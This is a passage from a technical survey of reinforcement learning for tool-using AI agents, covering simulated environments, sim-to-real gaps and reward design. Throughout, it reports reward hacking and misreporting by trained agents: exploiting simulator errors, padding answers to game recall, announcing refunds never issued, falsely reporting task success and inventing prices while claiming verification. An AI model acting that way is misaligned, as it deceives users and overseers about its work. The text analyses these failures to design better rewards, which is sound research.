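A tool usually has one correct reply. The same lookup in the same database returns the same record, so a program can check a simulated reply against the real one. A customer, however, can realistically respond in several ways. One might give her order number at once, and another only when the agent asks twice. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text simulators, observes that there is rarely a single right next state.

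A simulated customer can be believable on every turn and still be a poor sample of real customers. It may be too patient, or always write clear English. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which changing the user's language from English to Chinese raised the tool-calling error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. Models often chose the right tool but copied Chinese words into arguments where the tool expected English. An agent trained only with English-speaking customers would get no practice in avoiding this error. Researchers have trained airline-service agents with simulated customers. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench also uses a simulated customer for evaluation, so even scores treated as real results partly reflect performance in a simulation.

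Mistakes in a simulated reward harm training most directly. A wrong observation affects training through what the agent does next, but a wrong score can reverse the update on every token of the attempt. For example, a model that judges from the transcript might give a 1 to attempt 4 in the earlier group of four, which announced a refund but never issued it.

In Simia-RL, o4-mini both simulates the tools and scores the result, so an error in the simulation can also cause an error in the score. For example, if o4-mini confirms a refund that the real tool would have rejected, the transcript it scores then contains evidence that the task succeeded.

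### Fidelity of a step, a trajectory and a policy

Fidelity can mean that one predicted transition is correct, that a whole trajectory is consistent, or that a policy trained in simulation works in the real environment. Good results for single transitions are less reassuring than they look. If each transition is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, the probability that a 30-turn trajectory contains no error is

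$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

The survey cites one-step accuracy of about 99% for simulators of ALFWorld and SciWorld, two text worlds with compact states. Even at that accuracy, only about 74% of 30-turn trajectories would be free of error. Raising that share to 90% would require 99.65% accuracy at each step.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. Errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more trajectories are error-free than the formula predicts. But a simulator is likely to make more mistakes once one is in its context, so the trajectories that do contain errors may contain more of them than the formula suggests.

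For the trained policy, Liu and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as the score in simulation minus the score in the real environment:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi)$$

An agent trained in simulation can score differently on real tools because the two settings differ in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds and how the reward works. A small gap between the scores isn't enough to show that the training worked, since an agent that fails every task in both settings has a gap of zero. A fair test also compares the agent's score on the real tools with that of an agent trained on them.

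Accuracy per step does limit the gap. Suppose the simulated reward is always right, and every transition that the policy can meet is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. A simulated attempt then departs from a real one only after an error, so over $T$ turns, with a terminal reward between 0 and 1,

$$|J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi)| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 and 30 turns, the success rates in simulation and with the real tools can differ by at most 45 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation could therefore succeed only 35% of the time with the real tools.

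Chen and colleagues prove a related result for discounted rewards: real performance improves if the gain in simulation is larger than two penalties, one for the size of the policy update and one for the simulator's errors. Their bound on the gap between simulated and real reward contains the term

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P$$

where $\varepsilon_P$ is the worst transition error over all states and actions. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.02, the term comes to 15.2. This says nothing useful about a success rate, which can't differ by more than 1. The theorem explains which errors matter, but it doesn't give practical assurance that training in a simulator will work.

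### How often a simulated tool gets the state right

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict single transitions. To build it, the researchers let an agent act in small environments written in code and recorded the state before and after each call. The benchmark contains 400 calls from 167 environments. For each call, the model receives the complete state, the call and the tool's source code, and must predict the reply and the changes to the state. A program checks both for an exact match. Ordinary simulation is harder in one respect, because the simulator must usually work out the state from the history and guess the tool's rules.

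The benchmark covers seven large models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They got the state right 99–100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10–23% when it changed something. Accuracy was 36–72% for calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five. Liu and colleagues call this the "state-change cliff", but accuracy partly recovers for some larger updates that repeat one pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. With their reasoning modes turned on, the models got 19–25% of state-changing calls right.

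An exact match is a strict test. On calls with three or more changes, between 23% and 28% of the failures involved a value fixed only at run time, such as a clock reading, which no simulator could predict and which the agent may never need. Even if all those failures counted as successes, none of the six models in that breakdown would score above 42% on these calls.

The other errors are harder to excuse. Models often left out new records, such as an entry in a log. Four models rejected a call that submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three wrongly reported invalid latitudes, and the fourth reported duplicates within one minute, although the sightings were more than eleven days apart. In another case, a model answered that a task was already complete when the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

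For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states after three or more changes came with a fully correct reply, as in the refund example. A trainer who reads only the replies would greatly overestimate how accurate these simulators are.

Fine-tuning helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 6,230 recorded transitions got 45.3% of all states right, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, a difference of 12 calls out of 400. With five changes, the small model got only 2% right.

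### Two cases where simulated training came out ahead

DreamGym, the system of Chen and colleagues, trains agents in a simulator with 8 billion parameters. The simulator reads the task, the history and similar past transitions, reasons about the effect of the action, and writes the next web page as a short list of elements. It also supplies the reward. They tested the trained agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code host. The success rates, in per cent, were:

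| Model | GRPO, real sites | GRPO, simulated | PPO, real sites | PPO, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

Simulated training won all six comparisons. The paper's text reports scores above 30% for the agents trained in simulation, but its results table shows none higher than 14.5%. These agents never trained on the real sites, but their simulator was trained on 4,800 recorded trajectories, including successful ones from the best agents on the public leaderboard.

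Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the difficulty of the real environment. In their view, sparse rewards, limited exploration and the lack of scalable resets had made reinforcement learning on WebArena unworkable. Their real-environment baseline ran on four servers, which allowed four sessions at a time. The team restarted the servers by hand only after going through the whole task set, so changes made in one attempt could affect later tasks.

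*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already trained agents on the real sites with much better results. It also used 647 WebArena tasks for training and WebArena-Lite's 165 for testing. Its agents reached 33.9% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 44.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, which also appears in the table above. The agents first imitated 9,460 recorded trajectories, which alone gave 20.0% and 20.6%. Reinforcement learning on the real sites added the other 14 and 24 percentage points. Because the starting points and training methods differ, we can't tell from these figures how a well-run simulation would compare. They do show that real training on WebArena is possible, so DreamGym's result shows only that it beat one poorly equipped baseline.

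Part of DreamGym's advantage also came from generating harder variants of tasks on which the current agent has mixed success. When Chen and colleagues removed this feature, WebArena-Lite success fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, the same rate the 3-billion-parameter model reached when trained with GRPO on the real sites. Supplying new tasks is a strength of simulation, but it is separate from the quality of the simulated replies.

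Where training in the real environment worked properly, training in simulation usually did slightly worse. On WebShop, an online store built for research, and ALFWorld, simulated training scored lower in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 8.8 percentage points. But it needed no real interaction during reinforcement learning, while the baselines used 80,000 real steps, so a small drop in performance could still be worthwhile.

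More surprisingly, Li and colleagues' Simia-RL experiment found that training with a simulator improved a model more than training with the real tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench tasks that involve one office application, then tested it on tasks that involve two or three. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate simulated trajectories and scored 57.8% on two applications and 27.3% on three. GRPO with the real tools raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while GRPO with o4-mini as the simulator raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

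The proposed explanation is that the simulator gives richer feedback. In the paper's example, the real calendar returns only a fixed failure message, while the simulated one returns a message showing that the proposed meeting overlaps with a lunch break. The agent can then correct the meeting time and earn the reward, which provides a successful example for training.

The idea is plausible, but one example can't establish it. The simulated condition also changed the source of the reward, since o4-mini decided whether each attempt had succeeded. A better test would combine the real tools with o4-mini's scores, and the simulated tools with OfficeBench's own checks. If feedback is the cause, the simulated tools should keep their advantage under either scoring method. Another simple test would be to add the same explanations to the real calendar.

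The differences are also small enough that chance alone could produce them. The published percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the simulated agent's lead about two tasks in the first set and three in the second.

### What a simulated call costs

How much simulation saves, if anything, depends almost entirely on the tool. On WebArena, DreamGym cut training effort, counting both rollout time and GPU hours, to between a third and a fifth of what the baseline needed with the real environment. Those figures are totals for training rather than per call, and the baseline had to wait for four servers.

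Running an ordinary database takes far less computation than simulating one with a language model. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A 4-billion-parameter simulator that reads 5,000 tokens of state and source code and writes 300 would therefore need about 42 trillion operations for one refund call, while the database would only change a few fields. Amazon's sandboxes, described in the previous section, added a median of only 2.0 milliseconds per command.

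A large commercial model costs even more. Simia-RL samples 16 attempts per task and allows up to 40 rounds in each, so one task can require 640 calls to o4-mini, each with a context of up to 60,000 tokens, plus a judgement at the end of each attempt. Liu and colleagues report that their small simulator cut costs by over 90% compared with larger simulators in a pipeline for building environments. Simulation makes economic sense for a website that needs a browser and its own server, but much less for the refund agent's order table.

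### How an agent learns to exploit the errors

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns reward more probable, including actions that earn it only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the refund agent guesses an order number instead of searching for the customer's order. The real tool would return a "no such order" error. A simulator without a database may generate a plausible order record, which the agent then "refunds". If the other three attempts in the group search properly but fail later, the guess gets an advantage of +1.73. The update makes the policy guess more often, so the next batch contains more guesses to reward.

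A simulator's average accuracy on recorded attempts can be misleading. A simulator that responds wrongly to guesses might still be right 98% of the time if the agents in the recordings rarely guessed. Once the agent being trained guesses in every attempt, the error occurs every time, and the simulated score keeps rising while the real score stalls or falls.

One simulator in EnvSimBench, trained only on calls that changed the state, had this kind of weakness. Its overall state accuracy was the highest of the fine-tuned models, at 47.5%, so a team choosing by that measure alone would have picked it. But it never gave the correct reply to a call that failed or changed nothing, and it tended to write success messages where it should have written errors. An agent trained with it could learn that failed calls work.

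Even without such a reward, the agent's behaviour changes during training, and it reaches states that are missing from the simulator's training data. Most of the data for DreamGym's simulator came from competent web agents, so Chen and colleagues added trajectories from a random policy to cover more states. In unfamiliar states, a language model tends to predict what is typical. The invented latitude and duplicate rules in EnvSimBench look like this kind of error. Likewise, a simulator of a shop that never refunds opened headphones would tend to apply an average shop's refund policy.

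DreamGym also adds newly generated trajectories to the store the simulator retrieves examples from. This keeps the examples close to the current agent's behaviour, but they are the simulator's own predictions, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

### Reducing the errors

The most reliable way to simulate a tool with clear rules is to keep its state in code and let the code update it. A language model can write the program once, and engineers can then test it like any other. The agent might still learn to exploit a bug in the program, but engineers can reproduce the bug and fix it. Showing a language model the state and source code isn't enough, since the models in EnvSimBench had both and still made errors. A language model can still play the customer or write the text of a web page, while the program decides whether a refund goes through.

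Restricting the simulator's output helps less. A fixed format can rule out nonexistent fields, and asking only for the changes to a web page avoids copying thousands of unchanged tokens. But a $600 refund fits the format even when the correct amount is $60, and a format check won't detect a missing log entry unless someone has written a rule for it.

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, a technique from robotics in which the trainer varies the simulator so that the agent can't depend on one version of it. For tool-using agents, that could mean varying the timeouts, the wording of requests and the list of available tools. It protects only against differences the trainer thought to vary, so if every version of a simulated shop accepts invented order numbers, the agent still learns to invent them.

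Real rollouts can correct errors that nobody anticipated. After simulated training, Chen and colleagues continued with 5,000 real steps, compared with the baseline's 80,000. On WebShop and ALFWorld, these agents beat those trained only on the real environments in nine of twelve comparisons. On WebArena-Lite, the real steps did not consistently improve the agents trained in simulation, changing their scores by between −1.5 and +3.9 percentage points. This would be expected if the real training set-up was the weak point there.

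A trainer should also check the simulator against the real system during training. One way is to repeat the current agent's recent calls on the real tool, from the same starting state, and compare the replies and the resulting states. Lookups are easy to repeat, but refunds need a test account. The calls must come from the current agent because older ones won't contain the exploits it has since learned.

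The other check is to run the agent on complete real tasks at intervals and track the gap $G$. This also catches errors in the simulated customer and reward, but it takes many attempts. With 100 real attempts and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate will often be off by five percentage points and occasionally by ten. A small exploit can therefore go unnoticed in the overall score for some time, even when comparing individual calls would reveal it.

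## Choosing a reward for the finished task

Every attempt ends with a score, whether the tools are real or simulated, and training makes the agent better at earning that score. For the refund agent, a script computes the score by checking the shop's database. Many tasks have no such database. A search agent produces only an answer, and a travel-planning agent produces an itinerary that may meet only some of a customer's wishes. Trainers mostly choose among four kinds of terminal reward, and an agent can earn any of them without doing the job properly.

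| Reward | What it measures | What it misses | How the refund agent could earn it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the final state | Whether the database holds the right refund | How the agent got there, and any damage the test doesn't check | Refund everyone without reading the policy, if every customer in training is entitled to a refund |
| Match with a reference answer | Whether the final text agrees with a stored answer | Correct answers in other words, and whether the agent had evidence | Guess the most common amount |
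| Partial score | How many of the requirements the agent met | Whether the result is any use to the customer | Find the order, read the policy and stop |
| Model's judgement against a checklist | Whether a judge finds each item in the transcript | Anything the checklist omits or the judge can't verify | Announce a refund that it never issued |

A test of the final state is usually the hardest to fool, because an agent can't change a database just by saying that it did. False claims of success are common. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two 8-billion-parameter models on 309 desktop tasks. One model falsely reported success on 21.7% of the tasks and the other on 33.0%.

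The test still depends on the choice of tasks. If the policy allows a refund in every training task, the agent can learn to issue refunds without reading the policy. That strategy fails on added tasks where the customer isn't entitled to a refund and the correct result is an unchanged database. If half the customers are entitled to refunds, always refunding and never refunding both succeed only half the time.

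### Answers that match too easily

Exact matching, which Jin and colleagues used for their search agent, rejects "sixty dollars" when the reference is "$60". A looser rule accepts more correct answers but can also accept bad ones. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, trained search agents to fill in words deleted from Wikipedia passages and tried three rewards for the answer. One was token recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear anywhere in the agent's answer. The agent learned to add large amounts of irrelevant text, because extra text can raise recall but never lower it.

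The researchers then subtracted a penalty for length. With $|y|$ for the length of the agent's answer and $|y^*|$ for the length of the reference, the reward was

$$R_a = \mathrm{recall} - 0.2\,\min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|y^*|},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

An answer can be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty, and each further doubling in length lowers the reward by 0.2. Suppose the question is how much the shop refunded and the reference is "60 dollars". If each word counts as one token, the agent can use 16 words without penalty, so it can write "40, 50, 60 or 70 dollars" and receive the full reward. The trained agent's answers became shorter, but it similarly listed candidate answers.

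The third reward came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that compared the two answers and gave a 0 or a 1. It beat the other rewards by 34.71 and 19.48 points. That margin probably overstates its advantage, since a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also judged the comparison between rewards. However, the padding is clear from the answer lengths.

A correct answer can be a lucky guess. *AgentOmnia* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes an audit of suspicious attempts with high rewards. In one, the agent had to select suppliers and happened to produce the best plan without comparing all the options or showing that it could rule out the rest. Rewarding the agent for matching the best plan makes that kind of guessing more likely.

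### Partial credit on TravelPlanner

Suppose the trainer gives the refund agent a third of a point each for finding the right order, reading the policy and issuing the correct refund. The four attempts in the earlier example would earn 1, 1/3, 0 and 2/3, and GRPO would give them advantages of +1.34, −0.45, −1.34 and +0.45. Attempt 4 found the order and read the policy, and training now makes those correct steps more likely instead of less. But it also announced a refund that it never issued, and training makes that announcement more likely too.

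Wu and colleagues, who tested failing tools on TravelPlanner, also used the benchmark to compare partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards in their training pipeline, STAR. A language model converts each itinerary into a structured form, and a program checks it against eight common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the customer's requirements, such as a budget. For each group of checks, the micro score is the share that the itinerary passes, and the macro score is 1 only if it passes them all. An itinerary succeeds if both macro scores are 1.

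They compared four rewards:

- The dense sum adds up all the component scores, so every extra rule satisfied is worth something.
- The macro reward adds the two macro scores and the success score. It is 3 for a success, 1 if the itinerary passes only one of the two groups, and 0 otherwise.
- The success-only reward is 1 or 0.
- The staged reward uses the dense sum for the first two passes through the training data, the macro reward for the next two, and success only for the last.

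The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each was first trained to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories from a much larger DeepSeek model. GRPO then ran for five passes over about 1,000 synthetic queries, with eight attempts per query. Only the reward differed between runs. The table gives success rates on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test queries and average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions from outside TravelPlanner, both in per cent.

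| Training | 1.5B, travel | 3B, travel | 7B, travel | 1.5B, outside | 3B, outside | 7B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense sum | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Macro | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

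Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and that the 7B model does better with the dense sum. They also conclude that success-only rewards are suboptimal, because they were not the best at any model size.

The gaps are too small to support most of these conclusions. If we treat two tests of 1,000 queries as independent, the difference between two success rates near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. At 7B, the dense sum's lead over the success-only reward is 1.9 points, less than one standard error. At 1.5B, the staged reward's lead is 1.1 points, about half a standard error. All the models answered the same queries, so a query-by-query comparison might be more precise, but it still wouldn't account for differences between training runs. The published table has one result for each combination and no error bars.

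Never coming first is also weak evidence. If all four rewards were equally good, each would have a $(3/4)^3$, or 42%, chance of missing first place at all three sizes.

Some of the larger gaps may be real. At 7B, the staged reward trailed the dense sum by 5.8 points, about 2.7 standard errors, although a second training run could still change the gap. The proposed explanation for the small models, that they can't learn from rare successes, fits the results less well. If it were right, the dense sum should help them most, yet at 1.5B it did slightly worse than the success-only reward. Imitation training may already have made successes common enough to learn from. At a success rate of 6.9%, 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success if every query were equally hard.

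Every reward in the experiment improved on imitation alone, by at least 23 points at 1.5B, 34 at 3B and 37 at 7B. The choice among rewards changed the result by at most 5.8 points. A trainer whose starting model already succeeds occasionally could reasonably begin with the success-only reward, which has the fewest partial scores to exploit.

### Better at travel, worse at questions

The outside questions, where the only tool is a Wikipedia search, test whether training on travel plans improves tool use in general. At 7B, the model trained on the dense sum averaged 36.7%, down from 41.9% before reinforcement learning, even though it was the best travel planner of all. Wu and colleagues call this an alignment tax and attribute it to a reward so detailed that the model overfits to TravelPlanner.

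Accuracy fell on all seven question sets, so the drop is probably not due to an unlucky selection of questions. But nearly half of the average drop comes from one set, Bamboogle, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 37.6%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions but counts for a seventh of the average.

The cause of the drop is less certain. The success-only reward is the least detailed, yet it also reduced the 7B model's accuracy, to 38.7%. The dense sum improved on imitation at 1.5B and 3B. The staged reward gave the best average on outside tasks at 3B and the worst of the four at 1.5B. These results don't support a general rule about detailed rewards, but they show that an agent's travel score can rise while its performance on other tasks falls. A trainer who wants a generally useful agent needs to test it on other tasks before choosing a reward.

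### A checklist and a judge

TravelPlanner's rules are simple enough for a program to check. A program can't easily check whether the refund agent asked a sensible question or explained a refusal clearly, but a language model can. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the judging model a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each exchange with the user, instead of asking it for an overall score.

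GPT-5 builds the checklists from recorded conversations by breaking the agent's intended behaviour into items. This costs about ten cents per conversation. Each item contains a question, conditions for passing and failing, a pointer to the evidence in the recording, a weight, and any other items that the agent must satisfy first. The question in one item is whether the agent proposed cheaper vans, instead of writing a caption, once the payment exceeded the customer's $500 target.

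During training, a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token, decides which items the agent has satisfied. CM2 combines the results into one reward for the whole attempt, since rewards for each exchange or step led to earlier collapses:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, r_{t,c}$$

Here $L$ is the number of exchanges with the user, $r_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfied item $c$ in exchange $t$, and the weights $w_{t,c}$ within an exchange add up to 1.

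Yes-or-no items reduce the damage from an inconsistent judge. Suppose four equally good attempts receive overall marks of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the second attempt gets an advantage of +1.41 and the last gets −1.41. These are nearly as large as the advantage a real success would get among three failures. A judge that only has to decide whether the agent called the refund tool will produce fewer of these accidental differences.

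The user's later messages come from the recording, so an attempt that fails an essential item ends early. As printed, the formula divides by the number of exchanges in the attempt. An agent that scores 1 and 0.6 on two exchanges and is then stopped would earn 0.8, more than an agent that completes all five exchanges at an average of 0.75. Dividing by the five planned exchanges would reduce the first agent's reward to 0.32.

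Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 8,000 conversations, then used about 8,000 harder ones for reinforcement learning. As a control, they also trained a model to imitate the harder conversations. On each benchmark, CM2 scored higher than the better of the two imitation models: 26.8 versus 18.6 on τ²-Bench, 36.5 versus 26.8 on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4, and 68.2 versus 56.2 on ToolSandbox.

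The trained agent also beat its own judge on the latter two, where the judge scored 34.3 and 65.2. This is possible because checking one item against a transcript is easier than completing the task. The control rules out extra data as the explanation for the gains over imitation. Showing that a checklist works better than a single overall verdict from the same judge would need a separate comparison.

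A checklist can still reward the wrong thing. If an item checks only that the agent confirmed the refund, a false confirmation passes, so the item should refer to the refund call and its result. Items taken from one recording may also penalise another valid route, such as finding the order by email address instead of by number. In *AgentOmnia*'s audit, an agent planning a grocery purchase invented prices for items that weren't listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total. To catch such a claim, a judge has to compare it with the tool's output.

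A judge's average accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well it will work in training. A judge that accepts attempt 4's false announcement is still right about three of the four refund attempts, but the advantages become +1, −1, −1 and +1, so training reinforces the false announcement as strongly as the real refund. *AgentOmnia* therefore evaluates a judge partly by how often it reverses the sign of an advantage, how well it ranks the attempts in a group, and how consistently it scores the same attempt twice.

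### Paying for tool calls

An agent may also ignore a tool that would help it, and a trainer can respond by rewarding tool calls. If that reward doesn't depend on the result, the agent can collect it by making pointless calls. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) rewards a search agent's calls only when its answer also receives some reward. The paper's search engine is sensitive to wording, so an agent may have to rephrase a good query many times before it finds the evidence.

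A judge grades the answer $y$ as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With $N$ tool calls, the rewards for accuracy and effort are

$$R_{\mathrm{acc}} = 0.9\,y, \qquad R_{\mathrm{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\mathrm{acc}}$$

A correct answer earns 0.9 with no calls, 0.945 after ten and 0.99 after twenty, and the bonus stops growing at thirty. A wrong answer earns no bonus. The cap on the bonus also keeps it from outweighing accuracy, since an answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.776, less than a correct answer with no calls.

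However, dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo that restraint. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group answer correctly, half with ten calls and half with twenty. The rewards differ by only 0.045, but the advantages are −1 for ten calls and +1 for twenty, as large as if half the attempts had failed. The agent therefore learns to make more calls on easy questions. A repetition penalty of 0.05 per detected repeat discourages this, though an agent that varies its queries can avoid the penalty.

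The trained 9-billion-parameter agent scored higher than its starting model on all three search benchmarks, for example 59.8% versus 51.1% on XBench. Nong and colleagues' main comparisons test the length limit and how old search results are managed, but all of them include the bonus, so they don't show how much the bonus contributed.

Rewarding tool calls can increase tool use without improving accuracy. Fan and colleagues added a bonus for tool calls when training a computer-use agent, and the rate at which it used the spreadsheet tools rose from 0.03 to 0.33. Accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. They attribute this to the agent learning to choose the tools but not to use them correctly. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be calling the refund tool more often but with the wrong amount.

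### Attempts that run out of room

Every trainer sets a limit on the length of an attempt, and some attempts reach it before they produce a result. How the trainer scores them affects how long the agent keeps working. Suppose a group contains one success, two ordinary failures and one attempt that reaches the limit. GRPO would give these advantages:

| Treatment of the cut-off attempt | Success | Each failure | Cut-off attempt |
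|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, with reward 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave it out of the loss but count its 0 in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Leave it out completely | +1.41 | −0.71 | No update |
| Give it a reward of −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

Counting cut-off attempts as failures encourages the agent to finish sooner. That helps if the agent was wasting time, but if the limit is too tight, it discourages careful work and the agent may learn to stop before it has an answer. Nong and colleagues saw this pattern with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Many attempts hit the limit, then responses became much shorter and tool use dropped sharply. Only 67% of attempts produced a valid answer, compared with 99.9% at 128,000 tokens. When many attempts reach the limit, raising it is a better first step than changing the penalty.

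Excluding cut-off attempts avoids punishing good work that ran out of room. But it creates the kind of selection problem described earlier for crashed attempts, because it keeps long attempts that succeed and drops those that never finish. *AgentOmnia* warns that this may push the agent towards longer responses.

STAR leaves cut-off attempts out of the loss but keeps them in the group's average, which preserves some incentive to finish. If three attempts succeed and the fourth is cut off with a reward of 0, each success still gets an advantage of +0.58, whereas leaving the fourth out completely would make all the advantages zero. However, the loss doesn't directly discourage the behaviour that used up the space.

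When an attempt is cut off, *AgentOmnia* runs basic checks on it, such as checks for redundant or repeated tool calls. It discards attempts that pass, because their outcome is unknown, and gives a negative reward to those that fail. The team had found that failing agents often repeat calls until they are cut off instead of asking the user for missing information. The rule penalises this repetition without penalising a long, orderly search.

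The agent may still escape the penalty by changing each call slightly. The size of the penalty also matters. At −1, the two ordinary failures get an advantage of zero (see the table), so training on this group no longer discourages refunding the wrong amount.

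## Getting useful attempts when most of them fail

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies, but it only pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

For rewards of 0 or 1, a success probability of $p$ and a group of $G$ independent attempts, the probability of such a group is

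$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

where the first term covers groups that fail entirely and the second covers groups that succeed entirely. The last column of the table gives the number of attempts a trainer needs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate | Equal rewards, groups of 8 | Equal rewards, groups of 32 | Attempts for a likely success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 2,302 |
| 2% | 85% | 52% | 114 |
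| 20% | 17% | Under 0.1% | 11 |

At a success rate of 2%, it takes 50 attempts on average to get one success, whatever the group size. Groups of 32 are about three times as likely as groups of eight to contain both successes and failures, but they require four times as many attempts. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent whose attempts averaged 84 turns, so 50 attempts would take about 4,200 turns.

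The average success rate can also be a poor guide to how many groups will contain both successes and failures. Hou and colleagues' weaker starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, solved about 11% of its 3,200 training tasks overall, but it solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks and at most 0.5% of the medium and hard ones. At those rates, no more than about 3% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure. If every task had the average success rate, the figure would be 60%.

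### Imitating successful attempts

The usual first remedy is SFT on successful trajectories. If it raises the refund agent's success rate from 2% to 20%, the share of wasted groups of eight falls from 85% to 17%. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, uses a teacher model's verified solutions for the hard questions and the agent's own solutions for the easier ones.

SFT helps most when the starting model rarely succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, Hou and colleagues' weaker model improved from 11.2% to 15.9% with GRPO alone and to 24.4% with SFT followed by GRPO. Their stronger model started at 53.2% and reached 58.4% with GRPO alone and 59.9% with SFT first.

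SFT biases the model towards the teacher's particular solutions. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports one small case study with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on customer-service tasks. After 300 steps of GRPO, the run that began with imitation of an expert had a higher training reward than the run without it, but did no better on held-out tasks. The proposed explanation is that imitation taught patterns specific to the training tasks, and reinforcement learning then amplified them.

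*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from SFT. Plain SFT lowered the average score of Qwen3 models on three tool-use benchmarks, from 17.6 to 16.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 25.9 to 22.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding SFT before the paper's strongest reinforcement-learning baseline left the final score slightly lower at both sizes. Attempts had at most ten turns and the baseline assigned credit more finely than GRPO, so the agent may have needed initial SFT less than Hou and colleagues' coding agent did.

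In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a search agent reached about the same final accuracy with or without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although SFT did prevent malformed output. Reinforcement learning can also undo part of what SFT taught. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), SFT taught an agent that handles medication refill requests to question high-risk patients carefully. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the agent's total reward, but its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

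### Choosing tasks by difficulty

A trainer can run the current agent on each task a few times and keep the tasks where it sometimes succeeds. The success rate can be well below one half. At a success rate of 20%, 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures, and at 10%, 81% do.

*Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) filters questions for an agent that searches the web for text and images. It discards any question a model can answer from the text alone, from the opening image alone, or with a limited search. This removes easy questions but doesn't prove the others are solvable, so an expert model then searches for the answers and supplies successful trajectories.

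Trial attempts give poor estimates of the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks. If the true rate on a task is 2%, eight trials will all fail 85% of the time, so a filter that drops unsolved tasks would discard most such tasks. The estimates also go out of date as the agent improves.

Selection changes the mix of tasks the agent learns from. If the filter removes ordinary refusals because the refund agent already handles them well, the agent may go back to refunding everyone. Selection also stops helping when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as in Hou and colleagues' coding set.

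### Sampling again

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards any group whose attempts all earn the same reward and samples more attempts to replace it. At a success rate of 2%, getting a usable group of eight would take about 54 attempts on average. The new attempts come from the same policy, so a task that the agent can't solve uses up attempts without producing a usable group.

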